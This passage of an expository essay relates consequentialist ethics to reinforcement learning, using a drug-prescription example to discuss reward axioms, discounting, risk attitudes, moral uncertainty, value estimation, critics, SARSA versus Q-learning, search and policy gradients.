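3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
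5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they guarantee that a number can represent the value of each whole history. The fifth makes it possible to divide that number into rewards for single steps. If $t$ is the first step and $h$ is the rest of the history, the value is

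$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Some moral views break these conditions. Completeness fails if justice and mercy cannot be compared. Continuity fails for consequentialists who hold that no amount of happiness can justify violating a right. With an ordinary reward, a small enough probability of a violation would be worth accepting for a little more happiness.

An example from Bowling and colleagues shows that a limit on average harm can break independence. Suppose plan 1 has a benefit of 1 and a safety score of −1, while plan 2 has a benefit of 0 and a safety score of 1. The goal is to maximize the average benefit while keeping the average safety score at 0 or above. A coin toss between the plans meets the limit and plan 1 does not, so the coin toss is preferred. Suppose next that the coin toss and plan 1 each have only a 50% chance of going ahead, with plan 2 as the fallback. Both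 options now meet the limit, and plan 1 with the fallback is preferred because its average benefit is 0.5, against 0.25 for the coin toss with the fallback. Adding the same fallback to both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence, so no single reward can express this goal.

The fifth condition fails when the value of a step depends on what came before. Suppose a clinic has two doses of a drug for two equally sick patients, and fairness requires giving them one each. Either patient can get the first dose, but the other must then get the second. The difference in value between treating one patient and treating the other is therefore zero for the first dose but not for the second, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. A designer can fix this by including a record of earlier doses in the information that determines the reward.

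The theorem establishes which goals a reward can express, but not which goals are good. The goat theory and classical utilitarianism, which adds up pleasures and pains, can both meet all five conditions, but a theory that gives rights absolute priority cannot.

### Discounting

Reinforcement learning normally uses a fixed discount factor, though Bowling and colleagues let it vary from step to step. With a fixed factor of 0.99, a benefit of 100 that arrives 100 steps from now counts for $100 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 36.6$, so the agent would prefer an immediate benefit of 40. At 1,000 steps, the same benefit of 100 counts for about 0.004. This is hard to justify if happiness is what matters, because on the traditional view described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, happiness next year has the same value as happiness today.

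A discount factor is easier to defend as a probability. If a patient has a 1% chance of dying at each step, the patient has a 36.6% chance of surviving 100 steps to receive a benefit. An expectable consequentialist would also discount the benefit by that probability if the evidence supports the 1% figure. But this reasoning does not support a fixed factor, because the risk can vary. If the risk were 10% per step in intensive care, the factor there should be 0.9.

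*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a more general argument against fixed discount factors. In its example, an agent has to walk along a cliff forever and can choose among three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns values to four other routes, and none of the values looks irrational. Pitis then uses a fixed factor to calculate the rewards that would produce the values of the high path and the four other routes. Those rewards make the low path worth −30 instead of 100 and the middle path −20 instead of 0, so the middle path now ranks above the low one, and no fixed factor avoids the problem.

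Pitis proposes seven axioms for rational planning, which lead to a discount factor that depends on the state and action. This factor can exceed 1, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. For any preferences that satisfy the axioms, a version of the problem with a fixed discount factor still gives the best policy its correct value. That version may give other policies the wrong values, which matters if training does not find the best one.

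### Attitudes to risk

Suppose drug B has worse side effects than Jill thought and is worth 45 instead of 80. Drugs A and C still offer an even chance of 100 or nothing. Each has an expected return of 50, so maximising expected return means choosing either of them over B, even though half the patients would get no benefit. Expected return is neutral about risk, since it depends only on the average result and not on how widely results vary.

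The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of expectable consequentialism is also neutral about risk, but an evidence-relative theory need not be. Someone can accept the probabilities the evidence supports and still think Jill should prescribe B, which is certain to help.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this, *risk-weighted expected utility*. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* gives the formula. With the outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in order from worst to best, the value of an act is

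$$REU(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(P_i)\,[\,u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\,]$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability of getting $x_i$ or something better, $u$ is the value of an outcome, with $u(x_0)$ set at 0, and $r$ reflects the agent's attitude to risk. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use $r(p) = p^2$. Drug A guarantees at least 0 and has a 50% chance of adding 100, so it scores $0.5^2 \times 100 = 25$. Drug B still scores 45, so Jill should prescribe it. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak also regards people who maximize ordinary expected utility as rational, so her theory allows Jill to be cautious but doesn't require it.

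Reinforcement learning can also take risk into account, for example by subtracting a penalty for *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Both of drug A's possible results are 50 away from the mean, so its variance is 2,500. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit of variance, drug A scores $50 - 25 = 25$, the same as on Buchak's theory. With a penalty of 0.03, it scores $50 - 75 = -25$, while its score on Buchak's theory is still 25.

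| | Drug A or C | Drug B | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Buchak's theory, $r(p) = p^2$ | 25 | 45 | 0 |
| Variance penalty of 0.01 | 25 | 45 | 0 |
| Variance penalty of 0.03 | −25 | 45 | 0 |

If drug B were unavailable, the higher variance penalty would lead the agent to withhold a drug that might cure the patient and could not do harm. This happens because a variance penalty counts unusually good results against an act as well as unusually bad ones. In Buchak's theory, a chance of improvement can't lower an act's score, so it never has this result.

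Bowling and colleagues describe a related two-step problem. An agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. An agent that receives 1 first therefore turns down a second 1.

In Jill's one-step case, a designer could get the cautious prescription with an ordinary reward by raising the value of drug B from 45 to 55. But that value would then combine the benefit to the patient with the designer's attitude to risk.

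### Evidence about value

Jill may also be unsure how good an outcome is. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Michael Zimmerman argues that people ought to choose the prospectively best option. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is the option with the highest *expectable value* given the available evidence. Expectable value depends on evidence about value as well as evidence about what will happen. For each outcome, it uses an average of the values the outcome might have, weighted by how strongly the evidence supports each one, in place of the outcome's actual value.

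Suppose Jill knows exactly what side effects drug B has but not how bad they are to live with. Her evidence equally supports a value of 80 and a value of 10 for the drug, so its expectable value is 45 and A or C is still the better choice. If patients' reports then rule out the lower figure, B's expectable value rises to 80 and she should prescribe it. An agent trained with a fixed reward of 45 for drug B would keep prescribing A or C until someone changed the reward and retrained it.

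People can be uncertain about value as well as about side effects. Bykvist (2013), in *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism*, discusses people who value both human and animal lives but are unsure how the two compare in value. Some philosophers think consequentialism needs radical revision to account for evidence on such questions.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents that divide their credence among several moral theories. The simplest method gives each theory its own reward function and adds the rewards, weighted by credence. In one test case, a runaway trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it towards one. The utilitarian theory scores diverting it at −1 and doing nothing at −5, while the deontological theory scores them at −1 and 0. An agent with 25% credence in utilitarianism diverts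 the trolley, because the weighted utilitarian gain of $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ exceeds the weighted deontological loss of $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$. Multiplying all the deontological scores by ten does not change how that theory ranks the two actions, but it raises the loss to 7.5, and the agent does nothing. The method therefore needs a common scale, which the two theories may not have.

Ecoffet and Lehman tried two voting methods that don't need one. In *Nash voting*, each theory has an equal budget of votes to spend on actions, and the agent weights the votes by credence. In the single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, however many lives were at stake. Nash voting also missed a compromise in a harder version of the problem. *Variance voting* divides each theory's scores by their typical spread. It responded to the stakes and found the compromise. But when Ecoffet and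 Lehman added a "doomsday" option that both theories rejected, the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The new option increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones, which weakened the utilitarian vote.

The designer sets the credences in these experiments, though they could come from a survey. Ecoffet and Lehman show how to train an agent on many different credences so that a designer can adjust them later without retraining it, but the agent does not revise them in response to evidence. The Cake or Death agent comes closer to Zimmerman's standard because its companion's answer changes its belief about what is ethical. However, a designer has to specify in advance how far the agent should trust that answer.

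## How a value function is learned, and what evidence it holds

The drug values of 50, 80 and 50 came from a table that lists every outcome. A training program has no such table, so it learns to estimate the expected return from episodes, which record what the agent observed, what it did and what reward followed. Whether that estimate can take the place of Jill's evidence depends on how the program learns it and what information goes into it.

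### Learning from returns and from other estimates

The simplest method waits until an episode is over and then moves the estimate part of the way towards the return:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,]$$

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate. The *step size* $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The same rule applies to the value of an action. Suppose the current estimate for drug A is 60 and the step size is 0.1. If the next patient is type 2 and gets no benefit, the estimate falls by a tenth of 60, to 54. If the patient after that is type 1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference between 100 and 54, to 58.6.

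*Temporal-difference learning* doesn't wait for the end of the episode. Its target is the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two methods using predictions of the time left in a drive home. On leaving the highway, the driver expects to need another 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects to need another 10. The drive from the highway exit actually takes 23 minutes. With a step size of one half, the complete-return method raises the estimate for the exit from 15 to 19, but only once the driver is home. Temporal-difference learning raises it from 15 to 17.5 while the driver is still behind the truck, because the 10 minutes elapsed plus the 10 still expected make 20.

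*Bootstrapping* means training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. Sutton and Barto describe it as learning "a guess from a guess". If the policy is fixed and every state has its own entry in a table, the estimates still converge to the correct values, as long as the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. In practice, they usually converge faster than estimates trained on complete returns.

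With little data, the two methods can disagree. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a learner has data from eight episodes. One started in state A, moved to state B without a reward, and ended without a reward. The other seven started in B, and six of them ended with a reward of 1. Both methods give B a value of ¾, because six of the eight visits to it earned 1. The complete-return method gives A a value of 0, the only return that followed it. Temporal-difference learning, repeated on the same episodes until its estimates stop changing, gives A a value of ¾, because A led to B.

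Sutton and Barto expect ¾ to predict future episodes better if the process is Markov, meaning that what happens after B does not depend on how the agent got there. The eight episodes do not establish that it is, so they can support two different values for A, depending on what else the learner has reason to assume. Neither method accounts for how little data there is. The value of ¾ would be exactly right if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities, so temporal-difference learning in effect treats A as certain to lead to B after a single observation.

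### Why squared error leads to the average

Most problems have too many states for a table, so designers use a neural network that turns any input into an estimate. Researchers call such a network a *critic*. Training usually adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average squared difference between its estimates and the returns. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, show what this leads to. For a given input $x$ and estimate $v$, the average squared error and its derivative are

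$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}[(v - G)^2 \mid x], \qquad \frac{dL}{dv} = 2\,(v - \mathbb{E}[G \mid x])$$

The derivative is zero only when $v = \mathbb{E}[G \mid x]$, the average return among episodes with that input. Training lowers an estimate above this average, where the derivative is positive, and raises an estimate below it. For drug A, whose returns are 100 and 0 equally often, an estimate of 50 has an average squared error of 2,500, compared with 2,600 for an estimate of 60 and 5,000 for an estimate of 100. No estimate brings the error to zero, because the symptoms do not reveal the patient's type.

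Minimizing squared error leads to the average return, whereas minimizing the absolute difference would lead to the median. If 70% of patients were of type 1, drug A would have an average return of 70 but a median of 100. A critic that learned medians would rank A above B, although B has the higher expected value.

The average covers the training episodes, so it depends on the training distribution and on the policy that chooses the later actions. If the two types of patient are equally common in training, a network that receives only the symptoms converges to 50 for drugs A and C and 80 for drug B.

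Now suppose that a blood test detects a marker. Half of all patients have it. Of those who do, 90% are of type 1, and of those who don't, 90% are of type 2. A network that receives the test result learns different values from one that doesn't:

| | Marker present | Marker absent | Result not in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Drug B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug C | 10 | 90 | 50 |

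For a patient with the marker, 90 and 50 are both correct values for drug A, because they are averages given different information. The best prescription is A if the test has shown the marker and B if the test result is unknown.

A network can also fail to distinguish inputs, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Sutton and Barto trained estimates for 1,000 positions in a row, using one shared number for each block of 100. In the leftmost block, position 100 counted more than three times as much as position 1 because the agent visited it more often, which pulled the shared estimate towards the value of position 100. If a network failed to distinguish patients with and without the marker, and 70% of its training patients had it, its estimate for drug A would be $0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 10 = 66$, which is wrong for both groups.

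### Evidence in the weights and evidence in the input

Jill has two kinds of evidence about a patient with the marker. She learned from earlier cases that drug A usually works for such patients, and she knows from the blood test that this patient is one of them. In a trained network, what was learned from earlier cases is stored in the weights, and the test result is in the input.

The weights typically stay fixed once training ends. If drug A then fails in fifty patients with the marker, the program will still prescribe it to the next such patient unless someone retrains the network or includes the fifty results in its input. The estimate also doesn't show how much data produced it, so a value of 90 could come from twenty patients or twenty thousand.

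A single observation is often not enough, because earlier observations may also bear on the hidden state. The *history* $h$ contains everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. The *belief state* is the posterior, the probability of each hidden state given that history: $b(s) = \Pr(s \mid h)$. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

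Here $T$ is the probability that the hidden state changes from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A patient's type does not change, so only the observation changes the probabilities. Jill starts by giving each type a probability of 0.5. The marker appears in 90% of type 1 patients and 10% of type 2 patients, which gives $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. After scaling, type 1 has a probability of 0.9.

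The belief state contains everything in the history that affects the highest return an agent can expect. So the best drug is the same for two patients who have different test histories but the same probability of being type 1. But calculating the belief state requires knowing $T$ and $O$, and is usually impractical in large problems. Many agents instead use a *recurrent network*, which updates an internal memory at every step.

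Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether that memory comes to resemble a belief state. They trained recurrent networks only to estimate action values, in simulated tasks where they could calculate or approximate the correct beliefs. During training, the memory carried more and more information about the beliefs that mattered for the task, and less about those that didn't. Networks whose memory carried more of the relevant information also earned higher returns. Learning values can therefore lead a network to track evidence without being trained directly to do so, though the measurements do not show that it weighs the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

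### A value that changes by Bayes' rule

In some problems the value is a probability. For example, suppose a language model works on a mathematical problem by writing one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The value of the text so far is the probability that the model's final answer will be correct.

Wang and colleagues derive how one more token changes this value, assuming that the policy stays fixed. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token, $s'$ the text with the token added, and $R$ the final reward. The definition of conditional probability gives

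$$V(s') = \Pr(R{=}1 \mid s, a) = \frac{V(s)\,\Pr(a \mid s, R{=}1)}{\Pr(a \mid s)}$$

$$1 - V(s') = \Pr(R{=}0 \mid s, a) = \frac{(1 - V(s))\,\Pr(a \mid s, R{=}0)}{\Pr(a \mid s)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $\Pr(a \mid s)$:

$$\frac{V(s')}{1 - V(s')} = \frac{V(s)}{1 - V(s)} \times \frac{\Pr(a \mid s, R{=}1)}{\Pr(a \mid s, R{=}0)}$$

The new odds of success are the old odds multiplied by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as common the token is in attempts that succeed as in attempts that fail. At a value of 0.5, the odds are 1 to 1. A token that is twice as likely in successes makes them 2 to 1, so the value rises to 2/3. Another such token makes the odds 4 to 1 and the value 0.8. If the next token is four times as likely in failures, the value returns to 0.5. The ratio for Jill's blood marker is $0.9 / 0.1 = 9$, which is why it raised the probability of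 type 1 from 0.5 to 0.9.

Unlike the marker, a token comes from the agent itself, and the value depends on what this model tends to do next. A promising step may lower the value if the model usually gets the following steps wrong.

Wang and colleagues built a critic around this result. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so their critic produces one number per token, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. They used it with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. Two models of different sizes trained this way scored 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points higher on mathematical benchmarks than the same models trained with ordinary PPO.

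The new critic adds up numbers as Bayes' rule prescribes, but the rule describes the exact values, and the learned numbers need not match the true likelihood ratios. In a test with a fixed policy, the new critic correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell over a stretch of text only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same error function.

### An estimate is like a belief

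An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value does what would be best if its estimates were correct, so its choices are right by a belief-relative standard. They are also right by an evidence-relative standard if the evidence supports its estimates, or at least supports ranking the same action first.

Three ways of training Jill's program show the difference. In each case, the program has learned the correct value of 80 for drug B and is prescribing for a patient with the marker.

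| Training | Value of A that the evidence supports | Estimate for A | Prescription | Right on the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of patients, training completed | 90 | 90 | A | Yes |
| Thousands of patients, training stopped early | 90 | 75 | B | No |
| Only 20 patients with the marker, 14 of them type 1 | About 70 | 70 | B | Yes |

When training stops early, the data support A but the estimate does not yet reflect them. With only twenty patients, the estimate is further from the true average of 90, but prescribing B is right by the evidence-relative standard because the program cannot detect that its sample was unlucky.

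A critic can also fail to respond to evidence in its input. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a critic's values while a language model worked through mathematical problems. The value fell when the solution reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it, even though that mistake was already in the critic's input. Wu and colleagues explain that the value concerns the final answer, not the correctness of the current step. This can't be the whole explanation, because a mistake usually also makes a correct final answer less likely. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a single false claim lowered the measured chance of success by 0.99.

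Someone who knows how reliable an estimate is can still use it as evidence. Wu and colleagues used the critic's value at the end of each answer as a measure of confidence. On hard mathematical problems, the kind of task the model was trained on, its *calibration error* (roughly the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.061, the lowest of any model compared. On factual questions, which were not part of its training, the error was 0.665 and the model answered only about 3% correctly. A value of 0.9 is therefore good evidence that a mathematical answer is right but very poor evidence that a factual one is, and a user cannot tell from the value alone which case applies.

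To keep the evidence-relative standard distinct from the belief-relative one, we have to count a network's training data as part of its evidence, even though the finished network no longer has that data. A doctor is similarly answerable for studies whose details she has forgotten. If the network's estimates were its only evidence, its evidence would always support them, however badly its training had gone. The program whose training stopped early would then be right to prescribe B, and the evidence-relative standard would be as lenient as the belief-relative one.

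### Critics that receive more than the policy

A critic is needed only during training, so designers can give it information that the policy will never receive. If Jill's critic receives each patient's type, it assigns drug A a value of 100 for type 1 and 0 for type 2. An agent that chose by these values would act as plain consequentialism requires.

Training with such a critic can still produce a policy that is right on its own evidence. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that

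$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}[\,V^\pi(h, s)\,]$$

The value on the right is conditioned on both the history and the hidden state. Averaging it over the hidden states, weighted by the belief state, gives the value on the agent's own evidence. For a patient with the marker who receives drug A, that average is $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 0 = 90$. The policy cannot distinguish the two types among these patients, so over many episodes the values of 100 and 0 average to about 90. Baisero and Amato also prove that adding the hidden state does not change the average policy update.

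Their result requires the critic to receive the history as well as the hidden state. For example, two doctors might each have a type 1 patient with the marker. One has run the blood test and will prescribe A, for a return of 100. The other has not run it and will prescribe B, for a return of 80. A critic that receives only the patient's type has to give both situations the same value. Baisero and Amato show that the value of a hidden state alone is generally not well defined, and that even when it is, using it can bias training.

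In one set of tasks, an agent has to reach heaven and avoid hell, and can find out which way to go by visiting a priest. Only the agents whose critic received both the history and the hidden state learned to solve these tasks. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that the critic can use the policy's memory instead of the full history without introducing bias. In tests where one drone pursued another, a critic that used the policy's memory performed better than one that used the full history.

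Hidden information can help the critic learn even though it averages out. Baisero and Amato argue that the history already contains everything the correct value depends on. They suggest that the hidden state just makes that value easier to learn, and that a state drawn at random from the belief state would work equally well. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) finds that when the agent's memory is imperfect, giving the critic the hidden state removes errors that arise because the memory does not distinguish between different situations.

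*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic a different kind of extra information. A language model writes eight attempts at each mathematical problem, and a checker marks each one correct or incorrect. When the critic evaluates part of one attempt, it also receives two of the other seven with their marks, one correct and one incorrect if both exist, and otherwise two of the same kind. If all seven failed, the critic also receives the true answer. The policy receives only the problem and its own text so far. At the last position tested, this critic ranked a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one about 94% of the time, compared with 78% for an ordinary critic.

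Learning about the other attempts does not change the chance that this one will succeed, whereas learning the patient's type changes the expected return from drug A. The model writes the rest of its solution without access to the other attempts, so with a fixed policy the problem and the text so far already determine that chance. Liang and colleagues present value estimation as an information problem and prove that extra information cannot worsen the best achievable prediction. In their setup, the improvement has to come from estimating the same quantity more accurately. Their measurements fit this. They sampled 256 continuations from each partial solution to find its actual success rate, and at the last position the critic that sees other attempts had a mean squared error of about 0.05, against 0.15 for the ordinary critic.

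The resulting value still reflects the critic's evidence, not the policy's. An ideal reasoner could in principle work out the answer from the mathematical problem alone, without seeing other attempts. But a real model may have no reasonable way to tell that its solution is about to fail, while a critic that can compare it with a correct solution can tell easily. If "reasonably expectable" means what a limited reasoner could be expected to work out, a low value from this critic does not show that the failure was expectable for the policy.

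With this critic, the policy still learns to maximize its success rate given what it receives. Training subtracts the critic's value from the actual reward to judge whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. At each step that value is the same whichever token comes next, so on average subtracting it doesn't favour any token. The smaller of Liang and colleagues' two models averaged 50.3% on five mathematical benchmarks, against 43.5% with ordinary PPO. Without the marks on the other attempts it averaged 44.1%, and with only the true answer as extra information it averaged 45.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing correct and incorrect attempts, not from knowing the answer.

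If the critic's values determined the actions directly, the choices would be relative to evidence that includes graded attempts at the same problem, which a model facing a new problem does not have.

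## How an action gets chosen

Some agents take the action with the highest estimated value, and some use their estimates to guide a search through possible futures. Others follow a trained policy without using any value estimates when they act, even if they have learned accurate ones. All three designs can maximize expected return, but the third does not estimate the consequences of an action before taking it.

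### Acting on the highest value

The simplest agent compares $Q(s,a)$ for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. When the estimates are noisy, this rule favours actions whose values are overestimated. Jill's program would compare 50, 80 and 50 and prescribe B, which fits Roff's statement that the agent always calculates.

When further actions follow, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do next. The designer therefore has to decide whether to assume the agent's present conduct or ideal conduct. Two standard algorithms decide this differently. SARSA takes its name from the state, action, reward, next state and next action that appear in its update:

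$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,]$$

*Q-learning* replaces the next action with the best one:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\,]$$

SARSA updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next, so they describe the agent's current policy, including its mistakes. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. Its estimates approach $Q^*$, the value of taking an action and behaving optimally from then on.

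Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and SARSA on a grid with a cliff along its bottom edge. The agent has to get from one bottom corner to the other. Each step gives a reward of -1, and stepping off the cliff gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start. To keep exploring, the agent takes a random step one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge of the cliff, and the agent occasionally falls off. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. SARSA collects more reward during training, although Q-learning has learned the values of the optimal policy.

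The random steps explain the difference. A quarter of them go down, so each step along the edge has a 2.5% risk of falling. Over the ten squares above the cliff, the total risk is about 22%. The detour adds at most four steps, which lowers the expected return far less than a 22% risk of losing 100.

A single update shows how the risk enters SARSA's estimates. Suppose the agent steps right onto a square where the estimates are −5 for going right again, −7 for up or left, and −113 for down. Q-learning's target is $-1 - 5 = -6$. SARSA's target is also −6 if the agent next goes right, but it is −114 if the agent goes down, off the edge. SARSA's target averages −8.8 when each action is weighted by how often the agent takes it.

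*On-Policy Learning* gives a similar example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. Going close to the stairs may be optimal but dangerous for a robot that is still exploring. If the designer gradually reduces the random actions to zero, both algorithms converge to the optimal policy.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers disagree about the same choice of assumption. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best-qualified reviewer, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and no review will appear. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate one.

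*Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that Procrastinate ought to decline, because the value of accepting depends on what he would in fact do afterwards. *Possibilists* hold that he ought to accept, because he is able to accept and then write. Actualism seems to let him use a bad habit as an excuse, but accepting, as possibilists recommend, will lead to the worst outcome. Jackson and Pargetter partly address the problem with actualism by granting that he ought to accept and write, as a whole course of action, while denying that he ought to accept.

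Suppose the good review is worth 100, the adequate one 60 and no review 0, and Procrastinate writes 30% of the reviews he accepts. SARSA would learn a value of 30 for accepting, so an agent using it would decline. Q-learning would learn a value of 100, so an agent using it would accept.

Procrastinate's case differs from the cliff walk because he could write the review if he decided to, whereas the agent cannot decide to stop its random steps. Possibilists assume only good conduct that the agent is capable of, so they too would count the random steps as a hazard, like ice on the path. Q-learning leaves this hazard out, which makes it more optimistic than possibilism during training. Once the random steps stop, Q-learning's assumption that the agent won't take them is true, and actualists and possibilists can both recommend the edge.

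Expectable consequentialism seems closer to actualism, because it treats an agent's own future conduct as one more thing to predict. If Procrastinate's record makes it likely that he won't write the review, then a missing review is among the reasonably expectable consequences of accepting. On these numbers, he should accept only if his evidence makes it more than 60% likely that he will write it. So Q-learning's values are evidence-relative only when the agent has reason to expect that it will act well.

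### Searching ahead

An agent with a model of its environment can work out where actions lead without taking them. In chess and Go, the rules supply the model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) describes two programs that use such a model. AlphaGo combined a policy trained on expert moves and self-play, a value network that predicted the winner, and a tree search that used both to select moves. Its successor, AlphaZero, also trained its policy to imitate the results of the search.

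AlphaZero's search starts from the current position and follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network estimates that position's value and suggests moves from it. The program then includes the estimate in the running average of every move on the line, and searches again from the current position. It increasingly searches moves with high averages, and finally plays the move it has examined most.

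AlphaZero combines the two assumptions about future conduct. Its value network learns from games that AlphaZero plays against itself, so an estimate at the end of a line assumes AlphaZero's usual play. Within the lines it examines, the search increasingly favours the best moves it can find for each side.

This design comes closest of the three to reasonable consequentialism, because the agent estimates the consequences by examining them before it acts. Whether the estimate is reasonable still depends on the model and values it uses. In Jill's case there are no later moves to examine, so a search could only average over the two types of patient. If the agent's model wrongly gave type 1 a probability of 0.9, the agent would prescribe A.

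### Training a policy directly

A language model trained with PPO does not search, and its critic takes no part in choosing the next token. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well the critic could identify the best of five possible next steps in a mathematical solution. They estimated each step's chance of success from 256 sampled continuations. For most of training, the step the critic rated highest was the best one hardly more often than chance.

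The policy can learn anyway because the results of complete attempts also affect its updates. A short derivation shows how. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights and $\tau$ for everything that happens in one episode. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

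Without discounting, the expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward. Its *gradient*, written $\nabla J$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

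The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's probabilities disappear when the sum is differentiated because they do not depend on the weights. An agent can therefore estimate the gradient of expected return, called the *policy gradient*, from episodes without knowing how its environment works.

Subtracting the same number from the return whichever action the agent takes does not change the average, because $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and the probabilities always add up to 1. Rewards that came before an action also average out, since the action cannot affect them. With $V(s)$ as the number to subtract, the result is

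$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### Luck in a single update

Suppose Jill's program starts out equally likely to prescribe each drug, so its average return is 60. Prescribing drug A returns 100 for a patient of type 1, which is 40 above average, and 0 for a patient of type 2, which is 60 below. These differences average −10, which is drug A's true advantage. Drug B always returns 80, so its advantage is +20.

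To follow the updates, suppose the policy keeps a score for each drug, and each drug's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. With a step size of 0.01, one patient changes the probabilities as follows:

| Prescription | Return minus 60 | New probability of A | New probability of B | New probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, patient of type 1 | +40 | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| A, patient of type 2 | −60 | 22% | 39% | 39% |
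| B, either type | +20 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| C, patient of type 1 | −60 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| C, patient of type 2 | +40 | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Average update | | 32% | 36% | 32% |

Each update depends on the actual result. If one patient is lucky and does well on A, the program becomes more likely to prescribe A and less likely to prescribe B, even though A is no better a bet than before. The updates favour the drug with the best expectable consequences only on average.

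Even a single update departs slightly from plain consequentialism. The program reinforces B every time because it compares the result with its own average result, whereas plain consequentialism compares it with the best result available for that patient and so never counts B as right.

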